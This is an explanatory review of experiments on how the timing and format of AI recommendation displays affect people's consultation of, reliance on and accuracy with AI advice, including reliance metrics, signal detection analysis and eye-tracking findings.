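# How the display of AI recommendations affects their use and the quality of decisions: evidence from controlled experiments

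## How experiments on AI recommendation displays work

Many AI systems recommend an answer, such as a diagnosis or a verdict on a news claim, and leave a person, such as a doctor or an editor, to accept or reject it. The display is how the recommendation and its details appear on the screen. The recommendation can appear at once or on request, in a pop-up window or a fixed panel, and with or without reasons and confidence scores. Researchers study displays in controlled experiments by changing the screen while keeping the decision tasks the same, then comparing what people do.

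In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to imagine that they had to release assessments of whether claims are true. Each participant judged eight claims. The screen showed the claim, the AI system's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage and, for some participants, a few paragraphs of explanation. Two boxes held the documents behind the verdict, with their text hidden until the participant clicked. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research".

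The researchers put the documents inside the experiment instead of linking to outside websites, partly so that they could record who opened them. They chose the two answer buttons as a result of a pilot. At first, participants had to say whether the claim was true or false, and they often read the documents and skipped the AI output because they could answer without it.

People's behaviour in such a trial matters because organisations often keep a person in the process to catch the system's errors. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A reviewer who never looks at the output, or who approves all of it, catches no errors. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the process is weak because the person decides after the AI system has produced its output, and so has to tell good advice from bad while already influenced by it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026)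 argue in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that how well people engage with a system's output depends on how the system conveys it.

### From display to decision: three links

A display can affect a decision in three steps. First, it influences consultation, which means looking at the AI's output. Researchers measure consultation by how often people open or view the output and for how long. Consultation then influences reliance, which means letting the recommendation determine the final decision, and reliance influences the quality of that decision. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, formalize the end of this sequence by assuming that showing a doctor an algorithm's output changes what happens to the patient only by changing what the doctor decides. They note that a trial that finds no benefit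 therefore does not prove the assistance useless, because the tool may be delivering it badly.

A new display can change how people use or view a system without changing how often they follow its recommendations. Suppose a new layout doubles the number of people who open a window with details about the recommendation. Some of them find good reasons and follow a recommendation they would have rejected, while others find a gap in the reasons and reject one they would have followed. If the two groups are equally large, total reliance stays the same. An earlier survey, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), describes how an explanation can support a sound recommendation and expose a faulty one. It also separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action. People may report more trust in a system after a redesign and still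 make the same decisions as before.

More reliance improves decisions only where the recommendation is right. Suppose an AI system is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person alone would be right in 60, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 46 cases, of which the system is right in 28 and the person in 18. If the person follows the system in every disagreement, 70 decisions are correct, the same as for the system alone. Following it only in the 28 cases where it is right gives 88 correct decisions, and following it only in the 18 where it is wrong gives 42. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one.

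In a yes-or-no task, each switch from one's own answer to the system's changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of right recommendations among the decisions switched. Wang and Baiocchi derive this expression, with the algorithm's overall accuracy as *a*, for simulated decision-makers who yield to the algorithm equally often whether it is right or wrong. When *a* is one half, the gain is zero however often people switch. To improve decisions, a display therefore has to raise reliance mainly in cases where the recommendation is right.

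### Judge, advisor and the order of answers

Many of these experiments use the judge-advisor design, which psychologists developed to study advice between people. An advisor offers an opinion, which the judge may use or ignore when making the decision. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) traces this line of research back to work from 1997. In the newer experiments, the advisor is an AI system.

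Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used the design to study advice from one, three or five AI systems. In one of their tasks, a participant reads seven facts about a person from 1990s US census data, including age, occupation and weekly working hours. The participant predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. An AI prediction then appears with a short explanation, and the participant has to identify the features it highlighted before predicting and rating their confidence again. The researchers compare the two predictions to see whether the advice changed the participant's prediction, and they calculate their measures of reliance from the difference. Because the feature question makes everyone consult the advice, the experiment cannot show who would have looked at it unprompted.

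In a two-step procedure like this one, the person answers alone, sees the recommendation and then gives a final answer. In a one-step procedure, the recommendation appears together with the case (a concurrent display), and the person answers once. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in an earlier experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-ray images of dogs for 33 possible findings. In the two-step group, the AI output stayed hidden until the radiologist had entered provisional diagnoses and clicked a button. The researchers were concerned about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one considered first. The anchor can be the recommendation in a one-step procedure or the person's own first answer in a two-step procedure.

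According to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), asking participants to answer before they see the AI's recommendation gives researchers a baseline without AI and lets them separate cases where participants initially agreed with the AI from cases where they disagreed. But it can also affect the behaviour under study, because people who have just committed themselves to an answer may be less willing to follow the AI. As a compromise, that experiment had participants first work through all the cases alone, then see them again in random order with AI support.

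With on-demand display, people choose whether to see the AI's recommendation. In one condition of the face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues, participants decide whether two photographs show the same man and can press a key to see the AI system's answer. The system computes a prediction for every pair, but the researchers count a prediction as advice only if the participant has seen it. Someone who never presses the key will still agree with the system on most easy pairs, so counting that agreement as reliance would overstate how much people rely on the system.

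### Comparing one display with another

Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a display so that they can attribute differences in behaviour to the display. In a between-participants design, each person sees only one version. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal-finance decisions and randomly assigned each participant to one of two systems. One system advised on every decision, while the other withheld advice on some. The researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice and held the quality of the advice constant, so better advice could not explain a difference between the groups.

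In a within-participants design, every participant works with every display. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 lung cases. After reading a case, the doctor saw the AI system's diagnosis, clicked a button to open the explanation in a pop-up window, and chose one of three answers. The study combined four explanation formats with two levels of AI reliability, and each doctor diagnosed five cases under each of the eight combinations. The order of the combinations varied from doctor to doctor.

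Because each doctor serves as their own comparison, differences in skill between doctors matter less and the sample can be small. Chu and colleagues calculated that 16 participants would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The between-participants experiment in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) required 158 for an effect also classed as medium. Its researchers accepted the larger sample to avoid carryover, in which experience with one version changes how people behave with the next. Trust is especially prone to carryover because it changes with what people have just seen a system do.

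Varying the order in which participants see the displays spreads carryover from one display to the next evenly but does not remove it. Wang and Baiocchi examined 274 trials, from a search covering January 2023 to June 2026, that compared decisions with and without algorithmic assistance. In 124 trials, each participant stayed in one condition; in 65, each went through the conditions in sequence; and in 46, assisted and unassisted cases were mixed at random. Only 51 of the 274 examined whether the effect changes with repeated exposure. The mixed design is the most vulnerable to carryover, since a doctor who has grown used to an algorithm may also decide differently on cases where it is switched off. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people assistance throughout and others none, and starting or stopping it at staggered times for the rest. Researchers can then separate the effect of a first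 encounter from the effect of habit, and see how people decide after they lose the tool.

Comparing two displays shows which is better, but people may do worse with either than they would without AI. Including a control group without AI tests this. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) randomly assigned participants to five groups, which all judged whether a theme was present and marked the words that supported their judgement. One group worked without AI. Three saw an AI recommendation, either on its own, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth explored evidence and uncertainty but never saw a recommendation. The accuracy of the group without AI also indicates how difficult the task is. A two-step procedure, in which people answer before and after seeing the recommendation, provides a similar baseline without a separate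 group, but people may try less hard on their first answer because they know a recommendation is coming.

### Simulated advice and fixed error rates

An experiment on overreliance needs wrong recommendations, and a good model may produce too few of them. Researchers therefore often simulate the advice. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of earlier experiments, describes the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which researchers write the supposed model output themselves. This lets them set the accuracy, choose the type of error and attach any explanation they like. The survey also warns that invented output may not resemble what a model would produce, which weakens any conclusion about real systems. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) excluded simulated systems from their review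 of 82 studies because designers of explanations have to work within the limitations of real models and explanation methods.

Some experiments use real model output but select which of it to show. Tsuchiya and Baba trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each make a prediction, and kept only trees that were right in exactly 35 of 50 test cases. They chose tasks on which people alone are right 60 to 70 percent of the time, close to the trees' 70 percent, so that neither the person's answer nor the model's could simply be accepted. Kokje and colleagues ran a face-recognition model on their photographs and arranged the pairs so that the model was right on 92.5 percent of each block of 40. Participants knew that the system could err but not how often.

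The AI's error rate limits what an experiment can show. At 92.5 percent accuracy, a participant who judges 80 pairs with one display sees six wrong predictions, and researchers can estimate overreliance only from those six. At 70 percent, 15 of every 50 recommendations are wrong. This gives researchers many more errors to study, but participants may trust the system less than they would a more accurate one.

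Researchers also have to decide whether to tell participants the correct answers. Wolczynski and colleagues never did, because in finance and medicine the outcome of a decision often becomes known late or not at all. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, participants received feedback during training but not during the test. If participants received feedback after every case, they would learn the system's error rate, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the display from the effect of that learning.

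### Feature-importance explanations

Many displays include reasons for the recommendation, often as a feature-importance explanation. This gives each piece of information about a case a number for how much it contributed to the system's output. In a house-price example from *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, the lot size and number of rooms may contribute a lot to the estimate, and the distance to a school only a little. The display may show these numbers as a bar chart, highlighted words or a sentence.

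In a simple linear model, the contributions follow directly from the model's weights, but more complex models require separate methods. LIME alters the inputs of a single case, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear formula that holds near that case. SHAP adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Suppose a model estimates a house's price at $300,000 with no information, $340,000 with only the lot size, $320,000 with only the number of rooms, and $400,000 with both. Lot size adds $40,000 when it comes first and $80,000 when it comes second, so its contribution is $60,000. The number of rooms adds $20,000 or $60,000, which averages to $40,000. The two contributions add up to the $100,000 difference between the first estimate and the last.

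Tsuchiya and Baba took the three features with the largest SHAP contributions to each prediction and used the language model GPT-4o to turn them into a short text. Such an explanation, in any form, describes the model's calculation. The contributions still add up when the estimate is badly wrong, so the user has to notice signs of an error, such as a house price that depends mostly on the colour of the front door.

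## Measuring consultation, reliance and decision quality

Researchers can measure consultation, reliance and decision quality in several ways, and the choice of measures affects which display looks better. For example, two displays may lead to the same number of correct answers but quite different mistakes.

### Openings, viewing time and gaze

When users have to click or press a key to see information, the software can log each time they open it. Researchers then report the number of openings per decision, or the share of decisions with at least one. Averages need careful interpretation, because one opening for every two decisions can mean that everyone opened the detail window half the time, or that half the participants always opened it and the others never did.

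The time a window stays open is only an upper limit on reading time, since the user may look back at the case or away from the screen before closing it. A fixed explanation panel never opens or closes, so comparing it with a pop-up window requires a measure that works for both.

An eye tracker records where on the screen a person is looking, many times a second. Software divides the recording into fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. Researchers mark out areas of the screen, such as the case and the recommendation, and add up the length of the fixations in each to get its dwell time. Slow workers look longer at everything, so some researchers divide dwell time by total viewing time to get a gaze share. Studies that use eye tracking lose participants who move. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*,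 had to drop five of their 42 participants because the tracker could not follow their eyes.

Decision time is easier to record but includes everything from reading the case to hesitating over the answer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, participants took 28.9 seconds per decision when they saw only a recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without one. Accuracy did not differ significantly, so a short decision time alone does not show that a decision was careless.

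### Agreement, switching and the reliance formulas

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the recommendation. It works with any display, but it also counts answers the person would have given without AI.

If people answer before they see the recommendation, researchers can count how often they switch to it. Definitions of this "switch fraction" vary. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe it as a share of all decisions, while Cao and Huang describe it as a share of the decisions in which the person and the AI system initially disagreed. In the earlier example, the person and the system disagree in 46 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If the person switches in 20 of them, the switch fraction is 20 percent by the first definition and 43 percent by the second.

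For numerical answers, researchers use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the AI's. Someone who first estimates 40, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 45 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25.

None of these measures depends on whether the recommendation was right. In an earlier paper, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two that do:

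*Relative AI reliance* = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the final answer was right ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

*Relative self-reliance* = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the final answer was right ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person's first answer matches the recommendation, because the final answer then doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

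In the example, the system is right in 28 of the 46 disagreements and the person in 18. Suppose 14 of the person's 20 switches are to correct recommendations and 6 are to wrong ones. Relative AI reliance is then 14/28, or 50 percent, and relative self-reliance is 12/18, or 67 percent. If the person keeps every answer that matches the system's, they make 60 + 14 − 6 = 68 correct decisions.

Researchers more often calculate overreliance as the share of all wrong recommendations that people follow, which can give a very different picture from these measures. In the example, the system is wrong in 30 cases. The person switches from a right answer to the system's wrong one in 6 of them, and also gives the wrong answer in the 12 cases where both were wrong from the start. Overreliance is therefore 18/30, or 60 percent, although the system misled the person in only 6 cases. The 60 percent figure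 is useful to an organisation that wants to know how many of the system's errors get past its reviewers, while the 6 cases show how much harm the recommendations did.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance separately for right and wrong recommendations or in a similar way. Thirteen reported overreliance, eight underreliance, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. In twenty of the experiments, participants gave an answer before seeing the recommendation, which the relative measures require. To calculate relative reliance for a concurrent display, researchers would therefore have to ask for an answer before the recommendation appears, and the display would no longer be concurrent.

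*Beyond AI advice* pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, in tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In 21 percent of all cases, the AI was right and the person had first disagreed, and people then adopted its answer 34 percent of the time. In another 13 percent, the AI was wrong and the person had first been right, and people kept their answer 80 percent of the time. In every 100 decisions, people therefore gained about 7 correct answers by switching and lost between 2 and 3. If they had followed the AI in every disagreement, they would have gained 21 and lost 13, a larger net gain.

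Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. Half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the model. Relative AI reliance was 38.9 percent with highlights and 29.6 percent without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 69.5 percent with highlights and 71.9 percent without, which was not a significant difference. The researchers concluded that the highlights had not simply made people follow the AI more often, since that would have lowered self-reliance. But the uncertainty in the self-reliance figures is compatible with a real fall of up to ten percentage points, about as large as the rise in AI reliance.

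### Equal accuracy, different errors

Accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, is the most common measure of decision quality, and 16 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis reported it. Two displays can produce the same accuracy even when people use them very differently. For example, people might make 100 decisions between two options, with 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, because only one other option remains. People would therefore get 80 answers right if they accepted every recommendation, or if they rejected all 20 wrong ones and 20 of the right ones.

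| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 4 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with the AI | 92% | 76% |
| Overreliance | 80% (16 of 20) | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Underreliance | 5% (4 of 80) | 15% (12 of 80) |

Judged by accuracy alone, the two displays are equivalent. Which one is better depends on how much harm each type of error does. If following a wrong recommendation does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the errors under display A do 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 units of harm and those under display B do 8 × 4 + 12 = 44. If both types of error are equally harmful, the displays are equally good.

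Judging accuracy also requires a baseline. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither display in the table meets this standard, because someone who accepted all 100 recommendations would also be right 80 times. The participants in the hotel-review experiment didn't meet it either, because they were right in 54 to 56 percent of cases both before and after they saw the recommendation.

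### Sensitivity and decision criterion

Overreliance can fall because people get better at spotting errors or because they become more suspicious of every recommendation. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these explanations. In this theory, each recommendation leaves the user with an impression of how convincing it is. Right recommendations are more convincing on average than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *decision criterion* is how convincing a recommendation must be for the user to accept it.

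Researchers estimate both from two rates. Here, the hit rate, *H*, is the share of correct recommendations that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of wrong ones they accept. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A criterion of zero is neutral, and a negative one means the user accepts recommendations readily. Under display A, *H* is 0.95 and *F* is 0.80, so sensitivity is 0.80 and the criterion is −1.24. Under display B, *H* is 0.85 and *F* is 0.40, so sensitivity is 1.29 and the criterion is −0.39. Users of display B are better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but they lose this advantage by rejecting too many recommendations. If each group kept its sensitivity but used the criterion that maximises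 accuracy, users of display B would get about 83 decisions right and users of display A would get 80 or 81.

The best criterion for correcting a statement depends on how often the system errs and what is at stake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for people who check AI-assisted work for errors. If 80 percent of the statements are true and missing an error is as serious as making a needless correction, the checker should correct a statement only when the signs of error are at least four times as likely in a false statement as in a true one. If missing an error is four times as serious, the threshold drops to one. Overreliance, in these terms, means using a criterion that accepts statements too readily for the stakes.

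*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too seldom from the payoff lost by failing to distinguish cases where the AI should be followed from cases where it should not. It measures both losses against a rational decision-maker who faces the same task.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* used signal detection measures to compare five groups, 290 people in total, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It was conservative in the group without AI, at an estimated 1.16. It was 0.19 lower in the group that saw only a recommendation, 0.34 lower in the group that also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and 0.21 lower in the group that could also explore other interpretations. The group that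 explored evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly in criterion from the group without AI.

The researchers call this shift a hidden bias because it changes the mix of errors without visibly affecting accuracy. Its implications for reliance are less clear. A hit in this experiment meant correctly detecting a theme, so a lower criterion means that people said "the theme is present" on weaker evidence, whatever the AI had recommended. The result does not show that they followed more wrong recommendations. Because the group without AI was so reluctant to say a theme was present, a shift of 0.2 or 0.3 brought people closer to neutral. In a forensic search, the setting of the researchers' motivating example, the same shift would mean fewer missed suspects and more false accusations.

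Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ from that of other participants. The researchers therefore conclude that expertise does not protect against the bias. However, all the participants came from an online panel, so the experiment did not test professionals.

### What gaze reveals about reliance

If dwell time on a recommendation predicted whether people would follow it, a system could estimate reliance as it happened and react. Cao and Huang tested whether it does, using a spatial puzzle. Participants saw a picture of a structure made of 15 coloured cubes and filled in a four-by-four grid to show how it would look from above or from below. During practice rounds without AI, they got 99 percent of the squares right for the view from above and 49 percent for the view from below. In the experiment itself, the AI's suggested grid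 appeared once the participant had filled in four squares. The AI got 100, 97.5 or 49 percent of the squares right, depending on the group.

The analysis covered 347 puzzles solved by 35 people. People spent 13 percent of their viewing time on the AI's suggestion in the easy puzzles and 17 percent in the hard ones. The correlation between this gaze share and agreement with the AI was 0.19 at both levels of difficulty. That accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in agreement, although Cao and Huang describe the correlation as strong. They treated each person's puzzles as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Gaze share correlated somewhat more strongly with how much people said they had relied on the AI (0.30 for easy puzzles and 0.37 for hard ones) and hardly at all with how much they said they trusted it.

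Gaze share did not differ significantly between the three AI systems, but agreement was 98 percent with the perfect AI, 90 percent with the one that made small errors and 55 percent with the poor one. People looked at good and bad suggestions about equally but rejected far more of the bad ones. The 55 percent figure overstates reliance, because a poor suggestion still shares some squares with the right answer.

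Participants who look at the AI's suggestion for a long time may therefore be checking their own answer. Of the 24 participants who mentioned the AI when describing their strategy, 18 wrote that they had finished the puzzle themselves and then compared their answer with the AI's. Consistent with this, the gaze share in the easy puzzles rose from 9 percent in the first half of the time after the suggestion appeared to about 17 percent in the second half. In the hard puzzles, it was 17 percent throughout, perhaps because people needed help from the start.

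People can also look at evidence more because they are confused. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 54 people who judged factual claims with no AI, with a correct recommendation or with a wrong one. Participants made more fixations on the evidence when the recommendation was wrong than when it was correct, and they reported more mental effort. They judged 82 percent of claims correctly with wrong recommendations and 77 percent with correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gaze data alone cannot show whether the extra fixations reflected confusion, successful checking or both.

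Sun and colleagues also trained models to predict from gaze whether a decision was right and whether the person had found it hard. Most models were about 79 percent accurate at predicting correctness, which is no better than always predicting "right", because participants were right in about 79 percent of cases. A better test is how often a model ranks a right decision above a wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. The models scored between 41 and 62 percent on this test, which does not support the researchers' view that gaze predicts correctness relatively reliably.

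Predictions of mental effort were better but varied with the recommendation. On the same kind of ranking measure, one type of model scored 68 percent in cases without AI, 61 percent with wrong recommendations and 58 percent with right ones. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition and one on all three together, but they did not test a model trained in one condition on another, so how badly it would transfer is unknown. Still, the drop suggests that a gaze model calibrated on people working alone may work less well on people working with AI. Later gaze studies of clinicians have the same problem of interpretation.

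### Self-selection, fatigue and small numbers

The effect of a detail window is hard to measure because people choose whether to open it. Suppose that 30 of 100 participants open it and get 80 percent of their answers right, while the other 70 get 65 percent. The details may have helped, or careful people may be more likely both to open the window and to answer well. If people open it mainly on cases they find hard, the comparison can also underestimate how much the details help.

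Experiments can avoid selection bias by comparing everyone who could open the AI recommendation window, including those who never did, with a randomly assigned group that had no window. If the first group is 3 percentage points more accurate, 30 percent of its members opened the window, and having it available did not affect the others, then opening it raised accuracy by an average of 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 percentage points among those who did.

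Another problem is that participants may get tired during a long series of trials and start to accept whatever the AI recommends. Zhang, Tong and colleagues pointed out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023) that earlier experiments that found overreliance gave people 20 to 50 tasks. They asked 47 people to identify the occupations described in 50 short biographies with the help of an AI system. Some did all 50 in one session, and others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. One of the AI's predictions in every block of five was wrong, so the researchers could track overreliance through the series.

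In most groups, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. In the single session, the time per task fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Overreliance per participant did not differ significantly between the single session and the short sessions, and it declined slightly over the series only in the group that had short sessions and no explanations. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been as tiresome as one long sitting. Fatigue could explain the rise, but so could growing trust in a system that is right four times out of five. Whatever the cause, an average over 50 trials can misrepresent how people treat the first few recommendations they see.

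Some experiments replace the decision with an easier task, such as predicting what the AI will say. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) compared this kind of proxy task with the real decision. Both tasks used 24 photographs of meals and two kinds of explanation: four pictures of similar meals, or a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict on whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage, and 62 percent preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with AI recommendations. Of those who saw explanations, 63 percent preferred the AI that listed ingredients.

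The researchers suggest that the results differed because the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, which they can ignore in the real task. Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people thought aloud while doing the real task, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task.

Preferences in the real task were also a poor guide to performance. People trusted the AI more and found it more helpful when it explained its recommendations with ingredient lists rather than similar meals. But when the recommendation was wrong, they gave the right answer 48 percent of the time with ingredient lists and 63 percent with similar meals. When the recommendation was right, accuracy was about the same with both explanations. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would have chosen the display that led to more overreliance.

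That difference appeared only in the cases with wrong recommendations, and most experiments have few of those. If an experiment compares two groups of 50 people and each person sees 20 recommendations, 4 of them wrong, each group makes 200 relevant decisions. With overreliance around 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference between the displays is then about 10 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each group had about a dozen members and each block had one wrong prediction, so a single person could change a group's overreliance in a block by about eight percentage points.

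Small numbers also distort the signal detection measures. A person who catches all three errors in a test has a hit rate of 1, for which *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, which turns 3/3 into 3.5/4, or 0.875. This makes *z* finite, but no one can score higher than 0.875 on such a test. The relative reliance measures use even fewer cases, only those in which the person and the AI first disagreed. In the hotel-review experiment, eight of the 16 recommendations were wrong and people were right on their own a little over half the time, so each participant's relative self-reliance was based on about four reviews.

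## Recommendations shown at once, on request or after a first answer

A recommendation can appear with the case, when the user asks for it, or after the user has given an answer. Even with the same AI system, the timing can affect decisions through anchoring, the effort of asking and the chance to think first.

When the AI's recommendation is shown at once, people often anchor on it because they see it before forming their own answer. Someone who reads "match" above two photographs may start looking for features the faces share, and then accept an answer they would have rejected if they had looked at the photographs without it. Delaying the recommendation until people have given a first answer removes this anchor, but they can then anchor on their own answer instead.

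Effort matters because people weigh it against what they expect to gain. If they have to press a key or wait to see a recommendation, they may look only when they are unsure, and so miss some useful corrections as well as some misleading ones. If the recommendation pops up in a window unprompted, they have to make an effort to close it instead.

Thinking about a question before seeing the recommendation gives people something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation, and instead decide whether to follow the system from a general impression of its competence. As a remedy, they borrowed the "cognitive forcing function" from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgement at the moment of decision. A display can do something similar by hiding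 the recommendation until the user asks for it, delaying it, or requiring an answer first.

### Verdicts on request in face matching

Kokje and colleagues tested on-demand display with 80 people, who each judged 160 pairs of faces. For half the pairs, the system's verdict of "match" or "mismatch" appeared from the start. For the other half, participants could press a key to see it, and they did so 26.5 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays. When the system was right, people were slightly more accurate with the verdict shown from the start. When it was wrong, they were somewhat more accurate with the on-demand display, but that difference was not significant.

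The on-demand result combines two opposite patterns. When people asked for the verdict, they agreed with it more often than people who were shown it from the start. When they did not ask, their answers matched the system's unseen prediction less often. Either pattern can help or hurt, depending on whether the system is right.

The table gives rough estimates of the size of these effects, based on the odds ratios that Kokje and colleagues report, for 1,000 decisions by an average participant on average pairs. The estimates assume that people ask for a recommendation equally often when the system is right and when it is wrong.

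| | Decisions | Accuracy, on-demand | Accuracy, concurrent | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System right, person asks | 245 | 97% | 96% | +3 |
| System right, person does not ask | 680 | 94% | 96% | −11 |
| System wrong, person asks | 20 | 62% | 69% | −1 |
| System wrong, person does not ask | 55 | 81% | 69% | +7 |

Overall, the on-demand display lost two correct decisions per 1,000, far too few for the experiment to detect. People did not ask in 680 decisions where the system was right, which lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points, and in 55 where it was wrong, which raised their accuracy by 12 points. The net effect therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. If it had been right only 70 percent of the time and people had behaved in the same way, the on-demand display would have gained about 16 correct decisions per 1,000. In practice, people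 might also ask less often, or follow the recommendations less readily, if they noticed that the system was worse.

Accuracy was 81 percent when participants did not see a wrong verdict and 62 percent when they did, but the verdict may not have caused all of this difference because participants chose when to request it. They probably asked about pairs they were unsure of, and unsure people make more mistakes and follow advice more readily. The statistical model adjusts for each pair's average difficulty and each participant's skill, but it cannot adjust for how sure a participant felt about a particular pair. An experiment could measure the effect of seeing the verdict by granting only a random half of the requests. The comparison between the two displays does not have this problem, since the experiment balanced their order and the faces that appeared with each.

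In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict. The displays differed only in whether the system's score for the similarity of the two faces was on the screen from the start or appeared when people pressed a key. A score above 60 percent counted as a match. People asked for the score on 12 percent of the pairs where the verdict was right and 20 percent of those where it was wrong. Accuracy again did not differ significantly between the displays.

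People agreed with the verdict less often after asking for the score, although they agreed more often after asking for the verdict itself. When the verdict was right, those who asked for the score were also less accurate than people who had it on the screen throughout. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask for a verdict when they are undecided and for a score when they doubt the verdict. The score seldom removes that doubt, perhaps because a single number doesn't explain the verdict.

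The researchers also call the scores detrimental, because people who asked for verdicts in the first experiment did better than people who asked for scores in the second. This comparison is weak because the two experiments had different participants, and because it compares pairs on which people were undecided with pairs on which they already distrusted the system.

### How well people choose when to ask

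An on-demand display works best if people ask when they need help and the system can give it. An earlier test of this, *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), had students judge whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. On their own, they got about 95 percent of the easier images right and little more than half of the harder ones. The algorithm was right 70 percent of the time on both kinds, and the students knew this. The best strategy was therefore to ask about every hard image, accept the answer, and ignore the algorithm on the easy ones.

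The researchers first showed recommendations automatically, to 32 students judging dots and 55 judging mammograms. On hard images, the recommendations raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for dots and 13 for mammograms. Both groups reached about 60 percent, but would have reached 70 percent by following every recommendation. On easy images, the recommendations raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, so the wrong ones did little harm.

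In the next experiment, 162 students had to press a key and wait one second to see a recommendation. They requested one for 8 percent of the easy images and 30 to 40 percent of the hard ones, depending on their training. On hard images, they were right 67 percent of the time with a recommendation and 59 percent without one. On easy images, they were right 83 percent of the time with a recommendation and 95 percent without one, probably because the few they requested help with were images they had failed to see clearly.

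The students recognised when the algorithm was useful but asked for its recommendations too rarely. Liang and colleagues then told half of a new group of 65 students that using the algorithm on the hard images could get 70 percent of them right. Those students asked about 56 percent of the hard images and scored 65 percent, while the other half asked about 47 percent and scored 63 percent. Neither difference was significant. When students in these experiments asked about a hard image, they usually accepted the recommendation. Average agreement was at least 83 percent in every group, whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so students lost accuracy mainly by not asking. Some said they wanted to compete with the algorithm and saw its recommendations as a crutch.

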